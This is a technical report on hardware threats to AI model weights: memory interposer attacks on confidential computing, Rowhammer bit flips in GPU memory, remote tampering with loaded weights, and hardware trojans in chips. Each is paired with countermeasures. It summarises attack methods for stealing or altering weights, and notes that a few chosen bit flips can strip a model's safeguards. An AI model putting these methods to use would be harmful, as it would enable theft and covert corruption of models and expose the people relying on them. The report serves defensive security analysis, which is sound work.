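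WireTap, published at about the same time by Georgia Tech and Purdue University, also targeted DDR4 servers. Its interposer reads memory traffic without altering it. The researchers built a dictionary of ciphertexts and extracted the key that signs SGX attestation reports.

Much of the same team then attacked DDR5, the memory in current servers, with TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues built their monitoring setup for under $1,000 from second-hand equipment, using tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. Theirs could monitor only one memory channel, so they modified the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. The attacker therefore needs full control of the host's software and must be able to open the server. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack takes three minutes.

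TDX relies on an SGX enclave to certify its reports, so an attack on that enclave undermines both technologies. Chuang and colleagues extracted the enclave's key from a machine that Intel's attestation service rated as fully up to date, which let them forge reports for unprotected programs. AMD's latest processors hide ciphertext from the hypervisor to stop software attacks of this type, but an interposer can still read the ciphertext from the wires. The team used an interposer to extract a signing key from a confidential virtual machine on one of these chips.

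TEE.fail also defeated NVIDIA's attestation without attacking an NVIDIA chip. The researchers presented a report from a genuine accelerator in another computer as their own, and ran GPU workloads that passed the check despite having no TEE protection. This worked because the virtual machine is supposed to check the accelerator, and the researchers had forged a processor report for a virtual machine that didn't exist.

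DDR5's new command format prevents the address-swapping that Battering RAM uses, but De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues' *DDRop* (September 2026) describes another active attack that works on DDR5. An interposer makes the memory module discard a write and cuts the wire that would report the error, so the processor reads the old data as if it were new. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that this was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. Earlier attacks had only read data from such systems.

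When the TDX module sets up a new page table, it first writes empty entries. If the interposer drops those writes, the table keeps data that the attacker left there earlier, and the attacker's own virtual machine gains access to any address in memory. The researchers used this in two ways:

- They switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, and afterwards the host could copy the machine's memory in plaintext. They then restored the original settings, so the victim saw no sign of tampering.
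- They started a virtual machine of their own and overwrote the record of what it had loaded with the measurement of a trusted one. The processor then signed a report that vouched for the wrong software.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment | What the researchers achieved | Effect on NVIDIA attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Read and changed SGX memory; broke SEV-SNP attestation | None shown |
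| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Extracted SGX attestation key | None shown |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted Intel attestation key; extracted a signing key on AMD | Passed with another computer's report |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Read a TDX machine's memory; forged its own TDX measurement | None shown |

### What a thief could do with them

A thief with a stolen attestation key could get the data key for the weights directly from the key service. They could sign a processor report that contains their own public key, and the service would then encrypt the data key with that public key. They would still need a copy of the encrypted weights and an account that the service accepts, which many insiders have.

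TEE.fail allows the physical part of the attack to happen outside the data centre. The thief can buy a server with a suitable Intel processor, extract the processor's key and use it to sign the false report. Guards and cameras around the developer's own servers would not prevent this unless the key service accepts reports only from a list of known processors.

DDRop gets around such a list because it runs on the operator's own server, so the forged report comes from a processor that is on the list. The attacker must reach that particular machine and also control its hypervisor and startup firmware. A technician wouldn't normally have that control, but could work with a cloud administrator or use one of the BMC flaws that let an attacker take over the host. The interposer takes minutes to install, and the rest of the attack runs in software. Replacing a memory module normally means switching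 the server off, but hardware fails so often in the largest data centres that one more repair would attract little attention.

Several attacks published in 2026 need no physical access at all:

- *Mior* (2026) misdirects traffic inside AMD's processors while they are setting up SEV-SNP. The security processor believes it has initialised the protections, but its writes have gone to a device the attacker controls. The hypervisor can then read confidential virtual machines or forge their reports.
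- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor, using software alone.
- *SKYFALL* recovers data that a confidential virtual machine leaves in an AMD processor's cache.

A cloud administrator with full control of the host could attempt these attacks remotely, so the host's software can remain a threat even when nobody can open the server. Manufacturers can often fix the flaws they exploit with updates, but the weakness that the interposer attacks exploit is in the circuits. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change the memory encryption in existing processors.

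### Whether physical access can stay out of scope

Intel doesn't plan to issue vulnerability entries for WireTap or Battering RAM, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position for DDR5. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel also treats physical attacks as out of scope, and cites a 2021 paper in which it described these limits, four years before the interposer attacks on its servers.

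This position is defensible because a cloud provider can protect a building with guards, cameras and locked cages, while customers have no comparable way to check the provider's software. A product that defends against remote intruders, other tenants and most administrators is valuable even if it fails against physical attacks. If Intel and AMD had insisted on full protection, they might have been unable to encrypt enough memory for large workloads, leaving customers with less protection overall.

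However, cloud providers present confidential computing as a way to keep data private from the provider itself, which includes its technicians. Chuang and colleagues found many applications that use TEEs specifically to avoid trusting whoever runs the server. Researchers also describe the boundary differently. Gu and colleagues write that attackers in this threat model may have physical access to the host, and they exclude only sophisticated attacks such as opening the chip's package. An attack using a $159 board that fits into a memory slot falls between the two definitions.

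The vendors' exclusion of physical attacks matters more to an AI company that rents servers than to one that runs its own data centre. A company with its own data centre employs the technicians or chooses the contractor, so it was already responsible for controlling physical access. One that rents has no say in who opens the servers, so it must still trust the provider's staff and any government that can compel the provider to grant access. De Meulemeester and colleagues list both among the ways an attacker could install the researchers' device.

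The exclusion of physical access accurately describes what the products do, but the owner of valuable weights can't rely on TDX or SEV-SNP for protection from a technician who also controls the host's software. Physical access isn't the only exclusion to look for. AMD's *TDXRay* classes a set of side-channel techniques, which trace a virtual machine's memory accesses from the host, as known behaviour outside SEV-SNP's scope.

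### Proving who controls the server

The quickest remedy is to check who runs the server requesting the key. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organisation running a server sign a certificate for its processor's unique identifier. A key service would compare the identifier in the attestation report with the one in the certificate, and withhold the key unless the two match. In a prototype, this added about five milliseconds to each check. Intel offers a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors.

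This would stop a thief who extracted a key from a server bought online, because the key belongs to a processor that no trusted organisation has certified. It would also help with a more general problem in attestation. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to an encrypted connection, and none prevented an attacker from redirecting the connection to a compromised machine.

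Sakurai's scheme does not protect against the provider's own technicians, because it assumes that attackers can't physically reach the organisation's machines and leaves the organisation responsible for ensuring this. Operators therefore still need ordinary precautions, such as requiring two people for any repair and inspecting the memory slots afterwards. Measuring memory speed is no longer a good test, because DDRop's board runs at full speed, unlike the earlier DDR5 interposers. A module modified before delivery might also pass a visual inspection.

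### Changing the hardware

Better memory encryption would address the cause. Some recent Intel processors have an optional mode that adds a cryptographic integrity check to memory. It helps against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM, and it blocks DDRop's debug-mode attack. But attackers could still forge the measurement of their own virtual machine, because the old data they keep in place was valid when the processor wrote it. Turning the mode on is sensible, but it doesn't let the processor check that data is up to date. That check would require the tracking that Intel dropped, on a much larger scale, and Chuang and colleagues say it needs more research.

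Another option is to put the memory inside the processor's package, where an attacker cannot insert an interposer. Red Hot Cyber's *With 50 dollars and physical access to the server* names this as one of two lasting remedies for Battering RAM, along with stronger cryptography. Accelerators already have their memory in the package for speed, which is why none of these attacks read weights directly from a GPU. The host processor is harder to change because servers use large, replaceable memory modules. Packaged memory costs more, and when one part fails the operator has to replace everything in the package.

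A tamper-responding enclosure would protect the memory without redesigning the chips. Hardware security modules already surround their circuits with a mesh of fine wires and erase their keys if somebody drills through the mesh or opens the case. A similar enclosure around an AI server's processor and memory would make it much harder to fit an interposer unnoticed. A false alarm would be tolerable, because an encrypted copy of the weights is still stored elsewhere and the server could load it again after a fresh check.

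Sealed enclosures make maintenance difficult. Servers need cooling, and technicians have to replace faulty parts, so somebody must be able to open the enclosure and reseal it. If the same technicians do this unsupervised, the enclosure adds little protection. An operator could instead send sealed units to a separate workshop, but this would be slower and require more spare servers. The operator would also have to trust the workshop, and the seal would not reveal an interposer fitted before the unit was first closed.

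NVIDIA's design needs a confidential virtual machine on the host to hold the keys and prepare the weights, so an attack on the host's ordinary memory modules can undo the protection of a much better defended accelerator. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's AI accelerators, takes the more radical approach of removing the host processor from the trusted computing base. The weights arrive encrypted, and only the accelerator decrypts them. An interposer on the host's memory would capture ciphertext that the host never has the key to decrypt.

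The host still decides what work to send to the accelerator, so a malicious host could submit a program that copies the weights back out. Ascend-CC therefore has the accelerator verify the programs as well as the model. Security then depends more on the accelerator's firmware, and a flaw or malicious change in it would expose the weights, with no second chip to prevent this. Gu and colleagues note that researchers have had more freedom to try such designs on other accelerators than on NVIDIA's GPUs, whose hardware they can't modify. NVIDIA would have to make the change for the accelerators most AI companies use.

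## Experiments that alter weights in accelerator memory

A server can load a model from an intact, correctly signed file and still run weights that somebody has altered in the accelerator's memory. Since 2025, several research teams have changed data in that memory with ordinary programs that exploit Rowhammer, a physical weakness of memory chips. In October 2026 Eclypsium, working with NVIDIA, altered a model's loaded weights so that it gave misleading answers.

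### How Rowhammer flips bits

Accelerators use DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row about every 32 milliseconds. Reading any part of a row activates the whole row, and each activation slightly disturbs the rows beside it. If a program activates one row thousands of times between refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge for its bit to change. The program never writes to that cell, which may hold another user's data.

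Memory chips defend against this by tracking which rows a program activates unusually often and refreshing the neighbouring rows early. Attackers get around this defence by activating many decoy rows, so that the chip loses track of the row that matters. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, used the accelerator's many parallel threads to reach nearly 500,000 activations per refresh period. Spread evenly over 24 rows, that is about 21,000 each. Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, found that vulnerable cells on the same model of card typically flip after about 11,000 activations, so an attacker has enough to include the decoys.

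### What one flipped bit does to a weight

A common format for weights is 16-bit floating point (FP16). It has one sign bit *s*, five exponent bits *e* and ten fraction bits *m*, and for ordinary numbers the value is:

value = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

For a weight of 0.5, the stored exponent is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping its top bit gives 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768. Flipping any other bit changes the weight much less.

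| Bit flipped in a weight of 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.5005 |

Most weights are well below 1, and flipping the top exponent bit multiplies nearly all of them by 65,536. A weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311. The model adds up thousands of products of weights and inputs, so one enormous weight can dominate the sum, and the error then spreads through later layers. The top exponent bit of a small weight is 0, so the attacker needs a flip from 0 to 1. On the card that Hu and colleagues studied most closely, 347 of 379 flips went in that direction.

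With GPUHammer, Lin and colleagues were the first to flip bits in the memory of a discrete graphics card. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, which has 48 GB of GDDR6 memory and which cloud providers also rent out. They found only eight flips in the four memory banks they tested, but in each of five image-recognition models, a single flip lowered accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points, from a normal 57% to 80% to almost zero.

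The attack required that error correction be off, that the attacker's program share the card with the victim's, and that the attacker get the victim's weights placed where a bit could flip. The models were small and old by current standards. A bit flip would affect a large language model in a four-bit format differently, because a four-bit weight has only 16 possible values and can't jump to 32,768. But a flip in a block's scaling factor would distort every weight in the block.

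### From a flipped bit to control of the server

Rowhammer attacks published in 2026 target page tables instead of weights. A page table translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory, which keeps programs out of each other's data. NVIDIA's accelerators store these tables in their own memory, where Rowhammer can flip their bits. If a flip makes an entry in the attacker's table point to another page table, the attacker can edit that table and gain access to any location in the card's memory. They can then change any weight to any value, without needing a suitable bit flip for each one.

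Hu and colleagues used GDDRHammer to get from the card into the server. Because a page table entry can also point to host memory, their program gained read and write access to all of that memory, in 63 seconds on average. Finding a usable flip beforehand would take roughly five hours, since their average card gave 4.65 flips an hour and, by their most cautious estimate, about one in 21 is usable. They tested 25 cards and found flips on 16 of 17 RTX A6000s but on none of the eight cards from the next generation, Ada. This is the best evidence that the weakness is common on the A6000 and not a fault in one laboratory's card.

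A similar attack, GeForge, corrupts a higher level of the page tables. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that it caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on the workstation card.

GDDRHammer and GeForge can take over the host only if the IOMMU is off. This hardware limits which parts of host memory a device can reach. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) took over a server with the IOMMU on. The accelerator exchanges messages with NVIDIA's driver, the software that controls it, through buffers in host memory, so the IOMMU has to let the accelerator write to them. The driver used parts of these messages without checking them, and by falsifying those parts the team corrupted the operating system and gained root, its highest level of access. They found dozens of places in the driver with this kind of flaw.

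NVIDIA can fix the driver without changing hardware. GPUBreach recommends that the driver check everything it receives from the accelerator and store page tables away from users' data. NVIDIA told the researchers that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer.

GPUBreach also damaged models without changing any weights, by altering one instruction in the copy of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations, that was loaded on the card. The accuracy of the same five image models fell to about 0.1%, equivalent to random guessing among 1,000 categories, while their running time changed by less than 7%. Lin and colleagues call this stealthy because users can't inspect the code on the card and the answers still look valid. But an operator who tested the model on a few known images would notice the loss of accuracy.

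| Attack | Cards with flips | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000 | Error correction | IOMMU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | 16 | Off | Not involved | One flip destroyed a model's accuracy |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | RTX A6000 | 758 | Off | Off | Read and write access to all host memory |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | 18 | Off | Off | The same |
| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | 45 | Off | On | Root on the host |
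| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 114,488 | On | On or off, depending on the flip | Root on the host |

All these attacks start from a program with ordinary user rights. Even if an AI company never shares its accelerators with outsiders, its researchers and AI agents run their own programs on them. An insider who is allowed to use an accelerator but not to read a particular model on it could use Rowhammer to get around that restriction.

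### Error correction and high-bandwidth memory

NVIDIA's main advice against Rowhammer is to turn on error correction. The memory on these cards stores one check byte for each 16-byte block of data, which is enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three or more flips can look like a correctable error and go undetected. Error correction stopped every attack up to GPUBreach because flips were so rare that two almost never fell in the same block.

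*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) made bit flips much more common. Earlier attacks activated the decoy rows about as often as the rows that do the damage. GPUThor concentrated on the damaging rows and timed its pattern to coincide with the memory's defence. With error correction off, it caused between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four models of card. Of the affected blocks, 387 had two flips and two had three.

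GPUThor then tested an RTX A6000 with error correction turned on. About once an hour, the attack caused an error that the card could detect but not correct, which stops every program on the card until somebody resets the card. These errors alone let an attacker repeatedly take an accelerator out of service. After nine such errors in one memory bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card reported itself as defective.

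These errors can also give an attacker root. The card takes about 10 milliseconds to stop a program after it detects a double flip, and the team's program could use the corrupted page table in that time. That window is too short for GPUBreach's route through the driver, so the double-flip attack required the IOMMU to be off. An undetected triple flip left the program running, and the team used it to gain root even with the IOMMU on. They found only one exploitable triple flip, compared with 26 suitable double flips. Preparation took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes.

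Error correction is therefore still worth having, because with it an attack that would take minutes or hours takes days and may crash the card. But it uses 6.25% of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10%, and some cloud providers leave it off. Lin and colleagues rented their other GPUThor cards from a provider that gave them no way to turn it on.

None of these Rowhammer attacks has flipped a bit in high-bandwidth memory, which is used in the accelerators that run the largest models. GPUThor reports no flips on the one such card it tested, NVIDIA's A30, or on several newer cards with other types of memory. Tom's Hardware reports that tests on GDDR7 cards also failed.

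The failure to find bit flips on the A30 is only weak evidence that accelerators with high-bandwidth memory are safe. The A30 uses an older generation of that memory, and the attack used patterns developed for GDDR6. According to the GPUHammer paper, researchers with specialised test equipment have measured Rowhammer in high-bandwidth memory chips at around 20,000 activations. NVIDIA's notice says that its Hopper and Blackwell generations may be affected. Newer memory also corrects some errors inside the chip, which should help, but attackers have defeated that protection in ordinary server memory. Attacks have also improved quickly. On one model of card, the number of flips per gigabyte rose from 16 to more than 114,000 in little over a year, so a failure to find flips today may soon say little about whether a card is safe.

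### Weights that other users can read

An attacker who controls the page tables can also steal weights. In the GPUBreach experiments, the attacker shared a card with a server answering requests with a language model, and copied about 16 GB of its weights in around a minute and a half. Simple statistics of the copied weights, such as their average and spread, were enough to identify which of four model families they came from, even after fine-tuning. At the same rate, copying one accelerator's 37 GiB share of Kimi-K2.7-Code would take under four minutes, if the attack worked on a data centre accelerator at all.

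The next user of an accelerator can sometimes read leftover data without any such attack. *LeftoverLocals*, which Sorensen and Khlaaf published in 2024, showed that one user could reconstruct a language model's responses to another user from data left in a small working memory inside the GPU. The GPU's main memory is a more valuable target because it holds the weights. *GPUBreach* found that on the RTX A6000, NVIDIA's software overwrites main memory with zeros when a program releases it. This protects the weights of a model that has stopped running, provided that the erasure happens.

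### The Eclypsium demonstration

Random bit flips mostly make a model useless, which its operator will notice. Eclypsium's study, published on 29 October 2026, was about changes that an operator might miss. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), the company's announcement, describes NVIDIA as Eclypsium's partner in the demonstration.

The attack assumes the attacker already controls a component with access to the model's memory. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the study's warning of an "integrity gap" between the files a system verified and the model actually answering. According to Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026), drivers, firmware, management processors and other devices can all create this gap, and the easiest target is the host machine. An outsider might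 reach it through a BMC flaw, while some administrators already have the access they need.

The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* that the researchers in the demonstration altered the weights remotely and raised the model's estimate of the probability that China would invade Taiwan. A tampered model also advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium says that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users see no sign of it. That time presumably covers only the tampering, not gaining control of the server.

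NVIDIA's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of these hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory access protections block this attack. This is partly right, because an IOMMU can stop a compromised network card from changing weights in host memory, and confidential computing should stop the host's own software from doing so. But operators have to turn these protections on, and interposer attacks can defeat confidential computing. The protections work better against an attacker who controls one device than against an insider who can change the server's settings.

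Eclypsium sells monitoring for firmware, accelerators and other hardware in AI data centres, so it has a commercial reason to stress this danger. NVIDIA has the opposite interest, so its participation makes it more credible that the tampering worked. 何 adds that two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings. The study doesn't show that anybody has done this to a model in service, or that breaking into a well-run AI data centre is easy.

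A targeted change requires more knowledge of the model than random damage does, because the attacker has to work out which weights to alter so that one answer shifts and the rest stay normal. They can experiment on their own copy of an open-weight model, but they would first have to read the weights of a closed one, which the same access may allow. A targeted attack can require few changes. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson et al., 2025) describes removing a language model's safeguards with at most 25 chosen bit flips.

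An attacker may gain the most by altering a model that writes software. Eclypsium, in a report quoted by Geller, warns that altered weights could make a model choose unsafe components or weaken security certificate checks. The flaw would stay in the software even after the operator restored the correct weights.

### Detecting altered weights in memory

Error correction does not stop an attacker who can write to memory normally. When software writes a new weight, the memory stores a matching check byte, so the altered weight looks valid. Error correction therefore helps against Rowhammer but not against the kind of tampering that Eclypsium demonstrated.

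Operators can also watch the error counters for a sudden rise, which is a likely sign of Rowhammer. However, the GPUThor paper warns that the corrected-error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and that bit flips that escape detection never trigger a repair.

Hashing the weights again while they are in memory detects any change, whether random or deliberate. Checking one accelerator's share of Kimi-K2.7-Code would take under 40 milliseconds, based on Spoczynski and Melara's figure of less than a millisecond per gigabyte. Doing this every minute would use less than 0.1% of the accelerator's time. However, an attacker might alter the weights, wait for a particular request and restore them before the next check. Operators can make this riskier for the attacker by checking at random times.

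Re-hashing also has to cover more than the weights. Hashing the weights alone would have missed GPUBreach's change to the cuBLAS code, so the operator should also hash the program code on the accelerator. Eclypsium's report also lists system prompts, an operator's standing instructions to a model, among the things an attacker could alter in memory. As with stored files, the check is unreliable if the attacker controls the software that does the hashing.

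| Change in memory | Error correction | Re-hashing the weights | Comparing outputs across machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flipped bit in a block | Corrects it | Finds nothing, because the value is correct again | Finds nothing |
| Three or more flips in a block | May miss it | Detects it | Detects it if answers change |
| Deliberately rewritten weights | Misses it | Detects it, if the hashing software is sound | Detects it only on affected subjects |
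| Rewritten accelerator code | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it if answers change |

An operator can check a suspect server without trusting it by sending some of its requests to a second server and comparing the answers. The comparison needs some tolerance, because accelerators can round differently and language models' output is often partly random. Comparing the probabilities that each server gives to the same words is better than comparing finished texts. The second server should also have different firmware and administrators, or one attacker could alter both servers in the same way.

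The weakness of this method is that a targeted change affects few answers. If the operator rechecks a random fraction *f* of requests and the attacker alters *m* answers, the chance of rechecking at least one altered answer is:

1 − (1 − f)^m

If 1% of requests are rechecked, an attacker who alters 100 answers has about a 63% chance of being caught, but one who alters a single answer has a 1% chance. Fixed test questions would reveal the collapse in accuracy that GPUHammer caused, but probably not a shifted forecast about Taiwan, unless the test included that question.

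Training is harder to protect, because the weights legitimately change at every step and the operator has no expected digest to compare them with. An alteration made during training goes into the next checkpoint, which the developer may then sign as genuine. To find it, the developer could rerun a sample of training steps on other machines, starting from the same checkpoint and data, and compare the resulting weights. This requires software that gives the same results each time, or results close enough that rounding differences don't hide a deliberate change.

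## Hidden changes in chips and the tests that look for them

Signature checks, attestation and hashes of weights in memory all run on chips, and a chip with a malicious change to its circuit could falsify any of them. Researchers have shown that such a change, called a hardware trojan, can be as small as one added gate or two swapped ones, and that many standard tests miss it. A laboratory with the design files can find most changes made at the factory, but the inspection destroys the chip. The published studies also used chips far smaller than an AI accelerator.

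### Who could alter a chip

Most companies that design advanced chips pay another company, called a foundry, to manufacture them. Engineers describe the circuit in a programming language and add blocks licensed from other firms. Software tools turn this description into a network of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do one logical operation, and arrange them on the chip. The result is a layout file containing every shape the foundry has to print. The foundry uses it to make masks, the stencils for each layer of the chip. Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) point out in *A2* that different teams, and often different companies, handle these steps, so a rogue engineer at any of them could interfere.

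| Stage | Who has access | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit description | The chip company's engineers | Add a hidden function to the source code |
| Licensed blocks | The firms that sell them | Hide a function in a block the buyer can't fully inspect |
| Design tools | The tools' makers, or someone who tampers with them | Insert logic during translation |
| Layout | The chip company or a contractor | Add or replace cells, knowing what each one does |
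| Layout file and masks | Foundry staff, mask makers, or someone who intercepts the file | Swap cells or add them in empty space |
| Fabrication | The foundry's process engineers | Change the silicon itself |
| Packaging and delivery | Packaging firms and distributors | Substitute a different chip |

A change at the design stage can be elaborate. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) cites an early research trojan that gave an attacker complete control of a processor after it received one particular network packet. A foundry employee has a harder job, because the layout file shows only shapes and the employee must work out which matter.

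Changes made at the foundry are easier to look for than changes made during design, because an inspector can compare the finished chip with the layout file. A trojan added by a designer is already in that file, so the chip would match it. Detection studies that rely on this comparison assume that the design contains no trojans, so they don't cover insiders at the chip company, its suppliers of licensed blocks or the makers of its tools. A buyer depends on people reviewing the source code to catch trojans from these insiders, and the main attraction of open designs such as OpenTitan is that outsiders can do this review.

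### Trojans without extra circuitry

In 2013 Becker and colleagues showed that a trojan doesn't need added parts. Foundries mix small amounts of other elements, called dopants, into silicon to create the positive-type and negative-type regions that transistors need. Swapping the types in part of a gate can fix its output at 1, whatever its input. The wires and transistors keep their shapes and positions, so the gate looks normal in ordinary microscope images.

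They tried this on a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator produces each 128-bit number r by encrypting a counter c with a key K, both of which should be unpredictable:

r = AES(K, c)

The trojan fixes most of the bits in K and c, and the attacker chooses how many stay unpredictable. If 32 do, an attacker who knows the fixed values has to try about 4.3 billion possibilities, which would take an ordinary computer a few minutes. The output still looks random because the encryption scrambles it. The altered design passed its built-in self-test and NIST's statistical tests for random numbers.

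This trojan could defeat envelope encryption without compromising the key service. If a server generated the data key for its weights using only the compromised random number generator, a thief with the encrypted file could find the key by trial and error. Operating systems normally mix randomness from several sources, which would probably prevent this.

In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues showed that microscope inspection could find the kind of trojan Becker and colleagues had described a year earlier. Becker and colleagues had believed that such inspection couldn't realistically find it. Sugawara's team used a scanning electron microscope to see the dopant types in a purpose-built chip that used the same principle. Inspecting a whole chip this way is difficult. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability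 of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer, next to the transistors, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer.

### A trojan that counts with a capacitor

Yang and colleagues manufactured a working processor with a trojan in it. Their A2 attack adds a tiny circuit containing a capacitor. Each time a chosen wire switches between 0 and 1, the capacitor gains a little electric charge, which then slowly leaks away. Ordinary programs seldom switch that wire, so the capacitor stays nearly empty. A malicious program can switch the wire rapidly, and after roughly 7 to 14 cycles the charge is high enough to flip the bit that determines whether a program has full privileges.

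The attack worked on all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25 °C to 100 °C. Ordinary benchmark programs didn't set it off. Verification before manufacture would also miss it, because the attacker adds the circuit afterwards and the usual software simulates ones and zeros but not charge. The trigger needs as little as one gate, whereas a digital circuit that counted the same way needed 91 cells.

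Power and timing measurements would probably miss A2 as well. It delayed the chosen wire by about 1.2 picoseconds, less than the normal variation between chips, in a processor with a 4,000-picosecond clock cycle. But A2 occupies space that the layout file shows as filler, so someone who photographed the chip and compared it with the file would have a good chance of finding it. A dopant trojan is much harder to see, but it's difficult to give it a complicated trigger without extra circuitry, so ordinary tests are more likely to set it off.

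### Comparing chips with their design files

In the best public test of visual inspection, *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues used four chips from successive manufacturing generations, each named after the approximate size of its smallest features in nanometres. One team made ten changes per chip and the other had to find them. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains that the first team changed the design files because it couldn't alter finished chips, which is nearly equivalent for the purpose of finding differences.

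The searchers milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, destroying the chip, and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. Software then matched each cell with its position in the design file. Where the file showed filler, the software looked for vias, the small vertical metal connections found in working cells. It compared every other cell with a reference image of the same cell type.

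| Result | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, including every added cell, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Dust or debris caused 161 of the false alarms. These are good results for anyone who makes small security chips on older processes.

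At the speed used for the 28 nm chip, a single microscope would take about three and a half years to image one NVIDIA H100, which has 80 billion transistors on about 814 square millimetres. The area examined on the 28 nm chip was just under one square millimetre. Several microscopes could share the work, but the H100's features are much smaller and would require sharper images. At the 28 nm chip's false-alarm rate, every billion cells would also produce around 245,000 false alarms, which would take one person about 4,000 hours to check at a minute each.

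The buyer also needs the design files, which accelerator makers keep secret. In practice NVIDIA could check its foundry this way, but an AI company or cloud provider could not check NVIDIA.

### Cells that look alike

The three misses at 28 nm did not show whether a better microscope would solve the problem. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the published images to find out. They combined 50 examples of each cell type to cancel out noise, then scored pairs of equally wide cells by the share of their vias that matched. A score of 1 meant that two cells with different functions had identical via patterns.

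They found five such pairs in the 28 nm library, one at 90 nm and one at 40 nm. The 65 nm library had none, although its closest pair scored 0.97. Most of the lookalikes do opposite things. For example, a buffer passes its input on unchanged, while an inverter flips it. An attacker could therefore reverse a decision in the circuit by swapping one cell, without moving a wire.

To show what this could do, the researchers laid out a small open-source processor, Ibex, and disabled its privilege checks with three swaps in the 65 nm version and two in the 28 nm version. Every program then ran with full privileges. On a server, such a program could read keys and weights belonging to others. The team simulated the design but never manufactured it. The trojan is also crude, because the first ordinary program to attempt something forbidden would succeed and so reveal the trojan. Hiding it behind a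 rare trigger would take many more swaps.

Dorschel and colleagues also improved the detection method. It found every change from the 2023 experiment, though with many more false alarms at 65 nm, but it still can't distinguish between cells with identical vias. Those cells have to be dealt with at the design stage, where designers can tell their tools not to use the nine cell types involved. On the 28 nm design, this increased the area by only 0.013% and power by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble any cell that belongs in the design. The increases are so small that there is little reason not to exclude these cells, although somebody still has to photograph the chip, and excluding them doesn't help detect changes to dopants.

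The team expects lookalikes to become more common as features shrink. This is plausible, but the prediction is based on four libraries, all of which use an older kind of transistor than accelerators do.

### Looking without destroying

Electron microscopy leaves the chip unusable, so a buyer cannot install the chip that was checked. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) proposes a way to inspect the chip that will go into service. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a modified digital camera can photograph the circuit through the back of the chip while it is mounted on its board. An automated version takes seconds per square millimetre, according to *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* on Huang's blog, bunniestudios.

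Infrared light's wavelength of about 1,000 nm limits the detail it can show. An inspector has a reasonable chance of counting the gates on a 130 nm chip. On a 22 nm chip, a gate is only a few pixels wide, and the inspector can only bound the amount of extra circuitry to within a couple of dozen flip-flops (cells that store one bit). An H100 has about 100 transistors in each square micrometre, so the camera would blur them into one spot. The inspector would also have to remove whatever cools the chip, because its back must be exposed and preferably polished.

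Huang combines infrared imaging with scan chains, the test circuits that let a factory feed patterns into a chip and read out the results. A trojan could detect the test and output the correct results, but that would take extra gates, and the infrared image limits how many the chip could contain. The method works only if the manufacturer releases its test patterns and leaves the scan chain usable, and most do neither.

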